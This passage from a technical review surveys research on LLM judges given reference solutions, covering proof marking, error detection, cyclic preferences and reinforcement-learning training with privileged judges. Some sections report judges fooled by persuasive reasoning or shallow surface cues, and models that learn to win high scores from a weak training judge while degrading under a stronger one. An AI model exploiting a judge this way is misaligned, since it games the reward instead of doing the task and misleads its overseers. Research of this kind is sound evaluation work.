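The questions were in languages that the judge may have understood badly, and the reference solution was in English, so it could have helped the judge understand the question as well as check the reasoning. This part of the benefit would disappear for an English question. The results combine all the languages, so they don't show whether the gain was smaller in languages GPT-4o-mini knows well.

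The experiment used only one judge model. The results table gives neither the number of pairs nor any margin of error, although Sutawika and colleagues said in the ACL version's checklist that they had reported the number of examples and statistics such as error bars. If the verdicts were independent, the 13-point gain would need about 105 pairs for each judge to be statistically reliable. The 4-point loss would need about 800, as would the finding that the reference-free judge was worse than chance.

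These numbers are approximate, because using the same pairs for both judges usually lowers the number needed and taking many pairs from the same question raises it. The gain on pairs with two wrong answers is still the safest of the three results, because it needs far fewer pairs. The explanation based on consistency requires the reference-free judge to do much worse with two wrong answers than with two right ones, and the gap is 35 points. It does not require the judge to do worse than chance.

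### A cleaner design

A better experiment would ask every judge the same question, such as "Which response has the better reasoning?", and change only the information. It would then change the question separately. Four comparisons would answer most of the doubts:

| Compare this condition | With this one | To measure the effect of |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | No information | Knowing the answer |
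| Full solution | Final answer only | Seeing the steps |
| Full solution | Solution without its final result | Having an answer to match |
| "Which is closer to the solution?" | "Which has the better reasoning?" (full solution in both) | The wording of the question |

Comparing a full solution with a final answer alone matters most in practice, because many datasets contain only answers. The published experiment gave the judge a full solution, so it doesn't show whether an answer alone would help. Removing the final result from the solution would show whether a matching answer causes the loss when both responses are right.

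People who know the subject should also check the steps in the responses, so that the labels no longer depend on the final answers. The experiment should include naturally occurring slips as well as grafts. It should also include pairs, missing from the published table, that make a judge choose between sound reasoning and a correct answer, such as the careful count that slips to 46 against the lucky rounding that gives 47.

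The statistical analysis could follow Yeadon and colleagues' swap experiment. They fixed their main comparisons before running any judge on the swapped answers, and compared each judge's verdicts on the same solution under both conditions. They calculated margins of error by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole questions, each with all its solutions, because solutions to the same question are not independent. A pairwise version would also need to show the judge every pair in both orders.

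### Cyclic preferences

Sutawika and colleagues report another benefit of the reference, which doesn't depend on grafting. The privileged judge had fewer cyclic preferences than the reference-free judge, regardless of how many responses were compared. In a cycle, a pairwise judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the three responses can't be ranked. If a training method rewards each response for the share of comparisons it wins, these comparisons don't help it distinguish the three, because each wins half of its comparisons and gets the same reward.

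They used a measure from Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. For three responses to each prompt, it is:

percentage of non-transitive cases = 100 × (prompts with inconsistent verdicts) / (all prompts)

Verdicts are inconsistent, or non-transitive, when no ranking of the three responses (ties allowed) fits them. If A ties with B and B ties with C, for example, a win for either A or C over the other is inconsistent. Each of the three comparisons can end in a win, a loss or a tie, which gives 27 possible patterns. Of these, 14 are inconsistent, but only two are full cycles (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse). Xu, Ruis and colleagues treat a comparison as a tie when the judge's averaged preference for one response lies between 47.5% and 52.5%.

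On this measure, GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent on 4 to 8% of prompts, depending on which models' responses it compared. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21 to 23%. Without the band for ties, GPT-3.5-Turbo's figure fell to 2% or less, about the same as GPT-4-Turbo's. Most of its apparent inconsistency therefore involved near-ties. These were common because its preferences depended heavily on the order of the responses, so they tended to cancel out when averaged.

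Xu, Ruis and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5-Turbo had so few full cycles because it was following other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer responses. A judge that always picks the longest response will never produce a cycle, however bad its choices are. Fewer cycles therefore don't show that a judge has become more accurate.

The privileged judge's prompt could itself reduce cycles. A judge that could measure exactly how close each response is to one fixed solution would rank the responses on a single scale and could not produce a cycle, even if closeness had little to do with sound reasoning. "Preferable" is a looser standard, and a judge might favour one response for its clarity and another for its method. The reduction in cycles could therefore come from the question put to the judge, the reference or both.

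The measure was designed for three responses, but Sutawika and colleagues applied it to larger groups and found that inconsistency became more likely as the groups grew. In training they used groups of eight, which contain 56 sets of three. If 5% of those sets were inconsistent, an average group would contain nearly three of them. Inconsistency should therefore rise with group size even if the judge is no less reliable on any given set of three, so only the gap between the two judges at the same group size is informative.

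Experimenters could test whether the information in the reference reduces cycles by asking the privileged judge the same question but giving it the solution to a different problem. The judge would still have one fixed text to compare responses with, but the text wouldn't help it tell which response is right. If cycles became just as rare as with the correct solution, the improvement would come from having a fixed text for comparison rather than from information about the problem.

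## Reasoning marked by experts: partial credit and error finding

The grafting experiment treated reasoning as sound if its original final answer was right. Many mathematical proof problems have no final answer, so someone has to read the argument. Ma and colleagues had five people with experience of national or university competitions mark 435 proofs by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, three for each of 145 competition problems.

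The markers used the 0 to 7 scale of the major mathematics olympiads. A 7 means a complete proof, a 6 means a complete proof with a minor flaw, and a 0 means no useful progress. The marks in between give credit for sound steps in a failed attempt. Two or more people marked the same proof in 41% of cases, and their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

### Marking with a solution, a marking scheme or both

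Ma and colleagues then had six language models mark the same proofs. The table shows the results for o3, the most accurate of the six. Average error is the distance between o3's mark and the experts' mark. Bias is o3's mark minus the experts', so a positive figure means o3 was too generous.

| Given to o3 | Average error | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.68 | +0.92 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 |
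| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 |

Each error figure has a margin of about 0.12 to 0.15. The marking scheme helped more than the solution, and the two together cut the error by 43%.

All six judges did better with both the solution and the marking scheme than with neither, but five of them had a slightly lower error with the scheme alone than with both. Adding the solution to the scheme raised every judge's average mark. This helped o3, whose marks had been too low, but made most of the others' marks too high. A judge that sees the full solution may fill in gaps that the proof leaves open.

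Extra information did not make up for a weak judge. GPT-4o with both had an average error of 2.20, worse than o3 with neither.

Generosity alone wouldn't affect pairwise judging, because adding a point to every mark leaves the order unchanged. Ma and colleagues also measured how closely the judges' rankings matched the experts', using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if a judge ranks a problem's proofs exactly as the experts do and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. Averaged over the six judges, tau was 0.32 with no extra information, 0.41 with the reference solution, 0.47 with the marking scheme and 0.49 with both. Ignoring ties, this means the judges put roughly 66%, 71%, 74% and 75% of pairs in the right order. These approximate percentages suggest that the information improves pairwise verdicts too, but by less than the fall in o3's average error might imply.

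### Gauging progress towards a proof

Ma and colleagues argue that a judge without a solution or marking scheme can't gauge how much progress a proof has made. They compared the marks o3 gave with both and with neither. For weak proofs, which the experts had given 0 to 2, o3 with neither gave marks that were 1.7 points too high on average. For strong proofs, which the experts had given 5 to 7, o3's marks were 0.8 points higher with both than with neither.

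So the unaided judge bunched its marks towards the middle. This fits the explanation, because a judge that lacks the route to a proof can't distinguish an attempt that covers most of it from one that covers hardly any. But uncertainty for any other reason might also lead a judge to avoid extreme marks.

Part of the benefit arose because the experts had used the same marking schemes, so giving a judge the scheme also gave it the experts' criteria. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a new scheme that a model had written from the same material, o3's marks moved further from the experts' marks.

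In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by having the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, derive its own marking scheme from a reference solution. They tested it on two sets of human-marked proofs. One set came from MathArena, a website that evaluates models on recent competitions, and the other was Gemini's own solutions to 90 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the average error on the 7-point scale and the Spearman correlation with the human marks.

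| Given to the judge | MathArena: error | MathArena: correlation | Shortlist: error | Shortlist: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.32 | 0.63 | 1.76 | 0.60 |
| Reference solution | 2.27 | 0.72 | 1.58 | 0.71 |
| Solution and scheme derived from it | 1.49 | 0.75 | 1.26 | 0.74 |

The scheme accounted for most of the reduction in error, even though it contained no information about the human markers' own standard. Running the unaided judge several times and averaging its marks did not consistently help, so extra computation doesn't explain the improvement.

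Most of the gain in correlation came from the reference solution alone. A pairwise judge only has to rank two responses, so it may get much of the benefit from a reference solution without a marking scheme. But these correlations compare solutions to different problems, so some of the gain could come from the judge recognising which problems are hard. In Ma and colleagues' data, where tau compares proofs of the same problem, the solution alone still accounted for more than half of the total gain.

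The unaided judge was poor at giving marks. It almost never gave less than 3, and on MathArena its error of 2.32 was larger than the 1.87 that would result from giving every solution the average mark. It separated complete proofs from incomplete ones quite well, but was poor at telling incomplete proofs apart.

### Choosing among failed attempts

Ma and colleagues also tested whether more accurate marking helps a judge choose better proofs. o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and a judge chose the proof it marked highest for each problem. Choosing the best proof every time would have given an average expert mark of 4.62 points. The proofs chosen by an o3 judge with the solution and marking scheme, using the median of five runs, averaged 4.14. Those chosen by a judge that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48. An o3 judge with neither the solution nor the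 scheme did significantly worse than the judges with a scheme.

Many of these choices were between failed attempts. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 14 of the 29 problems had any proof with a mark of 6 or 7. Perfect proofs for all 14 would add only 14 × 7 / 29 = 3.38 points to the judge's average. For that average to reach 4.14, the proofs it chose for the other 15 problems must have averaged at least about 1.5 points.

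So the judge found partial progress in failed attempts, although 1.5 points is a minimum and doesn't show how much better it did than a random choice. The judge's task was easier in one respect than ranking two wrong answers to the counting problem, because the marking scheme listed the steps to look for.

### When a flawed proof resembles the reference

The gain can be much smaller. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors that should reduce the mark by a chosen amount. Two experts marked the resulting 48 solutions. Fourteen models then marked them, either with a reference solution and marking scheme or with neither.

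The extra information raised the models' agreement with the experts by only 0.06 on average, measured by weighted kappa, which penalises larger differences more. The best score was 0.53 without the information, and no model reached 0.70 with it, whereas the two experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-8B did worse with the solution and scheme than without them. Ospanov and colleagues found that these small models often made things up instead of following the reference.

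How the solutions were made may explain the small gain. An ordinary weak proof leaves out most of the reference's steps, and a judge can detect the omissions. These solutions began as correct proofs and still resembled them, so a judge that only compares the two texts will find a close match and may miss the one line that makes the argument fail.

The marks support this explanation. Even with the solution and scheme, Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-27B gave 1.4 to 2.2 points too many on average. On a larger set of solutions, where a model had inserted the errors, Qwen3.5-9B gave 0.6 points too many without the extra information and 3.2 too many with it. Qwen3.5-9B answered without reasoning first, which may have made it rely more on resemblance.

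### Passing or failing a whole proof

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues compared proofs with problems that have a final answer. Their judge, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, labelled each solution correct or incorrect. The table shows its precision, the share of the solutions it labelled correct that were in fact correct.

| Type of problem | Without a rubric | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs marked by people | 22.9% | 24.5% |
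| Problems with a final answer | 60.4% | 92.3% |

The rubric, or marking scheme, made a large difference only on problems that had an answer to match. On proofs, more than three-quarters of the solutions the judge passed were wrong, whether or not it had the rubric.

This seems to conflict with the results for partial credit. One reason could be that marking a proof 3 instead of 1 is a sizeable error on the 7-point scale but doesn't change a pass or fail verdict. That can't be the whole explanation, because this judge was passing proofs that should have failed. Its prompt was clearly part of the problem, since a stricter one raised precision on proofs to 57.6% without a rubric. With the stricter prompt, however, the judge also rejected 13% of the correct proofs.

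Expert marks don't guarantee that a test measures understanding, either. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues also examined the Open Proof Corpus, a set of human-marked proofs. They wrote a rule that rejects a proof if the problem contains the word "triangle", and otherwise accepts the proof only if it contains three dashes in a row. The rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It worked because models often fail at geometry, and because the OpenAI models that wrote many of the correct proofs use dashes to separate sections.

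### Experts comparing pairs of solutions

Zhou and colleagues ran the test closest to ordinary pairwise judging. They used 148 difficult problems from MathOdyssey, a mathematics benchmark, on which GPT-4 Turbo was right only about 10% of the time. Human experts compared 136 pairs of responses, and five language models compared the same pairs with and without a human-written reference solution.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained the most from the solution. Its correlation with the experts rose by 0.37, reaching 0.71, which implies about 0.34 without the solution. The other four judges gained between 0.18 and 0.36. Zhou and colleagues also tested a simple rule based only on whether each final answer is right, and its correlation was 0.60.

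Without the solution, Claude judged much worse than a rule that doesn't use the reasoning, but with the solution it beat the rule by 0.11. This margin roughly measures how much judging the reasoning adds once the right answer is known. By this estimate, checking final answers would account for about 70% of Claude's gain from having the solution.

The margin is uncertain, because with 136 pairs each correlation could be off by about 0.1. Claude may also have favoured its own work, since every pair included a response from Claude Sonnet. However, the margin is an average over all the pairs, including those with one right and one wrong response, where the rule worked well. Judging the reasoning could add more when both answers are wrong, because the rule can't separate them.

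### Finding the mistake in an unfinished solution

Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, used unfinished solutions to test whether a model recognises the mistake itself, because an unfinished solution has no final answer to compare with the reference.

The researchers took mathematics solutions written by three small Qwen3 models. Two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, each marked the first passage that contained an error. The researchers then cut every solution in two places, once before both marked passages and once after both. For each model size, this gave 200 pairs of partial solutions, with one valid and one erroneous partial solution from the same attempt in each pair. The Qwen3 model judged whether each partial solution was correct so far, with and without the full worked solution.

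| Judge | Accepts the valid part | Detects the error | Gets both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56.0% → 65.0% | 23.0% → 25.5% | 9.5% → 13.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.5% → 82.0% | 14.5% → 13.0% | 9.0% → 6.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.0% → 89.0% | 18.5% → 16.5% | 14.0% → 12.5% |

None of the changes in the last column is statistically reliable. All three models got both verdicts right less often than the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each verdict. They detected at most about a quarter of the errors, and some of their replies contained no readable verdict, which counted as wrong. A smaller test with 50 pairs of harder problems per model also found no reliable improvement.

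The models could use the worked solution, which raised their success rate by 23 to 26 points when they had to continue from a mistake and finish the problem. Qiu and Agarwal point out that a model can finish by solving the problem again from the solution, without identifying the mistake.

This result helps interpret the physics experiment by Yeadon and colleagues, in which judges given the true answer found fault with nearly all the solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Those judges could see that the final answer was wrong and then look for a step to blame. Here the answer was removed, so judges couldn't do this, and the reference no longer helped. But the judges in the physics experiment were also far stronger, so the two results don't show how much of the difference comes from removing the answer. The labels here also came from models rather than people, although two models had to agree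 that there was an error.

### Reasoning that persuades without being right

A reader who can't find the mistake in an argument may judge it by how convincing it sounds. Tu and colleagues found that a small judge accepted far more answers when it could see the reasoning. They also tested stronger judges, and there the outcome depended on who had written the reasoning.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more critical of answers from Qwen3-8B, a small model, when it saw the reasoning. The share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 29% to 8%, but the share of right answers it rejected rose from 9% to 44%. The reasoning had the opposite effect when the answers came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a much stronger model. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 12% to 63% for Claude and from 17% to 87% for GPT-4o.

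These were short factual questions, for which reasoning seldom provides independent evidence. The effect was weaker in mathematics, at least for a strong judge. On 140 answers to competition problems, half of them wrong, showing the reasoning lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 95.7% to 90.0% and the smaller Qwen3-14B's from 80.0% to 56.4%. The judges also had to answer without first reasoning in writing, so current judges that reason before giving a verdict may be less affected.

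Tu and colleagues also made some of the irrelevant sentences in their test false. GPT-4o accepted 18.4% of the answers when the reasoning began with four true irrelevant sentences, 13.4% when one of the four was false, and 23.4% when all four were false. Inserting the sentences had a strong effect on GPT-4o's verdicts, and the truth of the sentences had a much smaller one.

None of these judges had a reference answer. With the correct answer, a judge grading a single response should be harder to mislead with a fluent argument, because it can see that the conclusion is wrong. The answer helps less when both responses in a pair are wrong, since the judge could still prefer the more polished one.

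### How often sound reasoning ends in a wrong answer

The value of recognising sound reasoning behind a wrong answer depends partly on how common such cases are. Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite case, a right answer reached by flawed reasoning, in *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*. They had people check 120 responses by four models to questions about US civil procedure. Their percentages work out to 49 responses that chose the right option, 15 of which contained an error in the reasoning.

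Counts of sound reasoning with a wrong answer are harder to find, partly because definitions tend to exclude it. Mishra and colleagues describe an error they call a wrong conclusion from correct premises, but argue that the premises are actually incomplete, because if every stated step is true and the conclusion is still wrong, the model must have left out a necessary step. Yeadon and colleagues' definition also excludes such cases, because it counts any false step as an error.

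Sound reasoning that ends in a wrong answer could be common under a more forgiving definition, one that allows a slip in otherwise good work, because EngTrace attributes most wrong answers from several recent models to such slips. But a slip near the start can invalidate everything after it, so only some of these responses would deserve most of the marks. Researchers could avoid arguing over the word "sound" by reporting how many responses with wrong final answers earn, say, at least 5 out of 7 points from experts.

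There is equally little evidence on how well judges handle naturally occurring cases. In the grafting experiment, the privileged judge chose the sound reasoning in 60% of pairs with two wrong answers, but those wrong answers were artificial. Ma and colleagues read 50 proofs on which their best judge, which had a reference solution and a marking scheme, disagreed with the experts. They found that it gave too few marks about as often as too many. It sometimes penalised an early misstep in an otherwise correct proof, or deducted marks twice for the same flaw. It also gave too much credit to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme but relied on a false claim.

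### Valid solutions that differ from the reference

A common objection to references is that a judge may penalise a correct solution that uses a different method from the reference. For example, a solution to the counting problem might count the 53 numbers divisible by neither 3 nor 5 and subtract that from 100. A judge that applied the marking scheme literally would give this solution 1 mark out of 5, for the final answer.

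Ma and colleagues tried three sets of instructions for using the solution and scheme. The flexible version tells the judge to follow the scheme but to match a valid alternative step to the equivalent checkpoint. The strict version tells it to penalise any departure from the scheme. The minimal version gives little guidance. Each cell shows the average error, then Kendall's tau.

| Judge | Flexible | Strict | Minimal |
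|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96; 0.50 | 1.10; 0.46 | 1.04; 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34; 0.53 | 1.23; 0.48 | 1.42; 0.47 |
| o4-mini | 1.37; 0.48 | 1.27; 0.44 | 1.36; 0.44 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that strong judges can apply a scheme flexibly, while weaker ones need stricter instructions. Strict instructions lowered the average error of the two weaker judges because those judges had been too generous, but all three judges ranked the proofs better with the flexible version. This is a reason to prefer flexible instructions for pairwise judging, but only a tentative one, because the differences in tau are small and have no published margins of error.

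The experts had also agreed to credit valid alternative approaches, so a judge that often penalised these would have agreed with the experts less. A reference improved agreement overall, so any such losses were smaller than the benefits. But this gain is an average over all the proofs, and the judge could still have marked the few that took an unusual route too harshly.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that a full solution suits proofs better than a checklist, because a checklist fits badly when a problem can be proved in several ways. Ma and colleagues' results don't support this, since marking schemes reduced the error more than solutions did for all six judges. But their experts used the same schemes, which favours the schemes over the solutions.

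RefGrader deals with the objection by using more than one reference. The judge groups correct solutions by method and marks each response against the group most like it. If one group of solutions to the counting problem subtracted from 100, the judge would use those steps to build the marking scheme for a response that did the same. One version of RefGrader also awards marks for milestones, which are intermediate results that a response could reach by any method. On MathArena this version had an average error of 1.26, compared with 1.49 for the basic scheme. The approach depends on having several correct solutions. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues could collect many from an online forum because their problems came from famous competitions.

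## Training a model with a privileged judge

A reference available only during training can still have a lasting effect if the judge's verdicts shape the model. Sutawika and colleagues built their training method on this idea. Their results and those of similar studies help show whether better verdicts produce a better model.

### From verdicts to rewards

Reinforcement learning follows the fine-tuning on translated solutions, and for each question it works like this:

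1. The model writes eight responses in the language of the question.
2. The privileged judge compares all 28 pairs in both orders, which takes 56 judgments.
3. Each response gets a win rate, which is its average score over its seven comparisons.
4. A program adds the win rate to three other rewards, each worth 0 or 1. One is for the correct final answer, one for giving it in the required format, and one for writing more than 70% of the response in the right language.
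5. Training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

With 32 questions in each of 500 training steps, the judge makes about 900,000 judgments.

Here are the win rates for four failed attempts at the counting problem, whose answer is 47. A score of ½ means the judge changed its choice when the order changed.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Win rate |
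|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 33 + 20 − 6, with a slip to 46 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B: 33 + 20 = 53 | 0 | – | ½ | 1 | 0.50 |
| C: counts only the multiples of 3, answers 33 | 0 | ½ | – | 1 | 0.50 |
| D: guesses 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.00 |

Without the judge, the four responses would earn the same reward if they all met the format and language requirements. With the judge, training makes A more likely because its win rate is above the average of 0.5, and D less likely because its win rate is below it.

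The judge's ranking can at most cancel the advantage of a right answer. If D had guessed 47 and the judge had still ranked it last, D would have earned 1 for its answer and 0 for its win rate, the same total as A.

### Results with and without the reference

Sutawika and colleagues trained one model with the privileged judge and another with the reference-free judge. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

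| Benchmark | Reference-free judge | Privileged judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 74.2 | 75.3 | +1.1 |
| MT Math100 (translated MATH problems) | 53.6 | 56.8 | +3.2 |
| Belebele (reading comprehension) | 71.5 | 72.7 | +1.2 |
| Global MMLU Lite (general knowledge) | 54.7 | 53.7 | −1.0 |
| Average | 63.5 | 64.6 | +1.1 |

The reference helped most on the translated MATH problems, which are closest to the competition problems used in training. The results include no margins of error or repeated training runs, so a one-point difference in either direction could be chance.

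Sutawika and colleagues also trained a third model with no judge, using only the rewards for answer, format and language. It averaged 57.8%, compared with 61.9% for the model with the privileged judge. The table above gives the privileged model's average as 64.6%, and they don't explain the difference, so the averages from the two comparisons can't be combined. On MT Math100, however, the privileged model's score is 56.8% in both. If both comparisons used the same evaluation for MT Math100, accuracy was 44.5% with no judge, 53.6% with a reference-free judge and 56.8% with a privileged one. A reference-free judge would then give about three-quarters of the improvement that a privileged one gives.

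Training with the privileged judge improved accuracy over training without a judge most in languages the model knew badly. On MT Math100, accuracy rose from 12.6% to 35.9% in Telugu and from 11.9% to 27.1% in Swahili. But the model also used those languages less; the share of responses mostly in Telugu, for example, fell from 97% to 68%. Part of the gain may therefore come from reasoning in a language the model knows better, which the judge may have encouraged by comparing responses with an English solution. Switching languages can't explain the whole gain, because on MGSM accuracy in Telugu rose from 14.3% to 34.1% and every response was still in Telugu.

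### Why 13 points became one

Giving the judge the reference had raised its accuracy on grafted pairs with two wrong answers by 13 points, from 46.5% to 59.9%. The trained model gained about one point. These figures measure different things, but a short calculation (not in the paper) shows why the effect on training might be small.

Suppose that a judge prefers sound reasoning to flawed reasoning with probability *p*, and that its scores for two responses of the same kind average ½. In a group of *N* responses, the average win rate of the sound ones then exceeds that of the flawed ones by:

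advantage of sound reasoning = N(p − ½) / (N − 1)

The number of sound responses in the group doesn't matter, as long as there is at least one sound and one unsound response. For eight responses with wrong answers, the advantage for sound reasoning is −0.04 with the reference-free judge, a slight penalty, and +0.11 with the privileged judge, a modest bonus compared with the 1 that a correct answer is worth.

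When some of the answers are right, both judges favour them. By the same formula, a response with sound reasoning and a right answer has a win rate 0.30 higher than a flawed one under the reference-free judge and 0.41 higher under the privileged judge. Adding the reward for the answer brings the total advantages to 1.30 and 1.41. The reference changes little here because the program that checks answers already provides most of the useful information. The answer key therefore still shaped the model in the "reference-free" run, where only the judge's prompt lacked references.

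Pairs with two wrong answers also become rarer as the model improves. Two independent attempts would both be wrong about 61% of the time before reinforcement learning, but only 16% of the time once the model reaches 60% accuracy. The reference should therefore matter most early in training, and if its benefit is that the model learns faster, that might not show up in the final score.

Training also depends on properties of the judge other than accuracy. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with judges that checked each response against a list of criteria, either marking each criterion true or false or rating it from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the ratings were less accurate than the true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, yet the models trained on ratings scored higher in seven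 of eight comparisons, though many of the differences were small. This is probably because ratings produce fewer ties, so the model can learn from more of its responses. A win rate over seven pairwise comparisons can already take 15 values, so a pairwise judge has much of this advantage with or without a reference.

### What the reference-free judge preferred

Sutawika and colleagues also had the reference-free judge compare the trained models' responses. It preferred those of the model trained on the privileged judge's verdicts to those of the model trained on its own. This makes it less likely that the first model merely learned to score well with a judge that sees the reference, for example by copying the style of English solutions.

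But both judges are GPT-4o-mini. If GPT-4o-mini favours longer or more polished responses, the model could have learned to write that way under either judge, and both judges would reward it. Sutawika and colleagues describe the result as overcoming self-preference, but that term usually means a judge favouring its own text, and GPT-4o-mini wrote neither model's responses.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that a training judge's scores can be misleading. Models trained with small Qwen3-1.7B judges all eventually earned very high scores from those judges. But when the training judge didn't reason before its verdict, the model's scores from a much larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, fell to a very low level even as its scores from the training judge rose. The decline was milder when the training judge reasoned first.

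The benchmark results are better evidence than the judge's preference because accuracy on questions with known answers is harder to exploit in this way. A stronger judge from another developer would also provide a more convincing comparison than GPT-4o-mini.

### When the judge supplies the whole reward

A reference should matter more when no program can check the answers. Shi and colleagues tested this on general requests. DeepSeek-V3 wrote references for 60,000 instructions, and two small models first learned to imitate them. Each model then wrote five responses to every instruction and judged all ten pairs itself, with or without the reference. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trained each model to favour its best response over its worst.

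The models in both arms had already been trained on the references, so the difference between the arms comes from the judging stage. The scores below come from an LLM judge that compared the trained models' responses with GPT-4's.

| Source of the preferences | Llama 3 8B: AlpacaEval | Llama 3 8B: Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5 7B: AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5 7B: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
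| ROUGE (shared words and phrases) | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| BERTScore (similar meaning) | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| The model, without a reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| The model, with a reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| ArmoRM, a trained reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Giving the model a reference added 2.3 to 5.6 points. It did about as well as ArmoRM, which needed preference data for training. The gains on AlpacaEval are well outside the 0.7-point margins of error, but on Arena-Hard the margins are 2 to 3 points and overlap.

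Training results may also vary more than these margins suggest. When Shi and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with references from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, giving the judge a reference added only 1.8 points on AlpacaEval but 16.6 on Arena-Hard. The AlpacaEval gain shrank while the Arena-Hard gain more than tripled, and the change in reference quality doesn't obviously explain both.

The evaluation may also reward resemblance to DeepSeek-V3, which scores 84.8 and 94.9 on the two benchmarks, so a model that writes more like it should score higher. Even training with ROUGE, which measures only shared wording, raised Llama's Arena-Hard score by 9.9 points. A judge with the reference can detect errors that a reference-free judge misses, but it can also favour DeepSeek's style, and these scores don't separate the two effects. Both models improved substantially on coding and mathematics,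 where detecting errors should matter most.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, found a larger difference on medical questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B using only rewards from GPT-4o-mini, which graded responses one at a time. Their benchmark, HealthBench, scores responses against criteria written by physicians.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
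| Judge's rating, no reference | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Marking scheme written without a reference | 32.0% |
| Marking scheme written from a reference | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points when it had no marking scheme. A marking scheme written without any reference helped just as much, so part of the benefit may come from telling the judge what to look for. The reference answers helped more when given to the judge than when used as examples for the model to imitate. GPT-4o-mini was both the training judge and the evaluator, though it used the physicians' criteria in the evaluation.

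*AgentEvolver* (2025) reports a similar pattern for AI agents. A basic judge barely improved the agent. Giving the judge scoring principles helped, and adding a reference solution brought a further substantial improvement.

### When the model that sees the solution is a teacher

On-policy self-distillation uses two copies of the same model, a student and a teacher. The student receives only the problem and writes a response. The teacher, whose weights stay fixed, also receives the worked solution. At every point in the student's response, the teacher gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

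In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) tested whether students improve because their teachers see the solution, by training students whose teachers had no solution. The table shows how many percentage points Qwen3-1.7B gained on new problems after 100 training steps.

| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Gain |
|---|---|
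| Nothing | +1.8 |
| The answer to another problem | +1.7 |
| The correct final answer | +2.4 |
| A long, complete reasoning trace | +2.4 |
| A polished solution | +3.1 |

More than half of the largest gain appeared without any reference. The polished solution added 1.3 points (95% interval 0.2 to 2.4), but even this gain was not reliable after correcting for testing six kinds of reference. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, the complete trace added 2.0 points after 50 steps. By step 100, that model performed worse than before training, with or without the trace.

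The teacher could help even without a solution because it ran in thinking mode, reasoning at length before answering, while the student practised answering directly. The student could therefore benefit from the teacher's thinking mode as well as from anything the teacher had seen.

With this combination of modes, Qiu and Agarwal found that after 100 steps, students whose teachers saw only the problem outscored those whose teachers also saw the solution. When the students answered without thinking mode, the differences were 1.4 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 15.2 for the 4-billion and 8.6 for the 8-billion. Only the 1.4-point difference could be due to chance. At step 20, the students whose teachers saw the solution had been ahead by 1 to 2 points, so stopping there would have led to the opposite conclusion.

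The solution can still help if training uses it differently. Qiu and Agarwal also ran the teacher and student in the same thinking mode, so the teacher's access to the solution was the only difference between them. After 100 steps, the standard method had lowered students' accuracy by 1.9 to 3.6 points. A variant called Purified OPSD, which discounts the part of the teacher's signal that depends only on the solution, had raised it by 0.7 to 1.9 points.

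### How far the lesson applies to judges

A teacher guides what the student writes next, whereas a judge only ranks what the model has already written. In the counting problem, a teacher given the solution might favour "subtract 6" before anything in the student's working gives a reason to look for an overlap. The student would then learn to write a step it can't work out. A judge can't cause this problem, because it can only reward an attempt in which the model subtracted 6 by itself. For the same reason, a judge can't teach a step that none of the attempts contains.

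The finding that a solution adds little therefore doesn't transfer directly from teachers to judges. However, Qiu and Agarwal's models could use a solution to finish a problem but not to recognise errors reliably. This weakness may matter more in a judge than in a teacher, because most of a judge's work is recognising errors.

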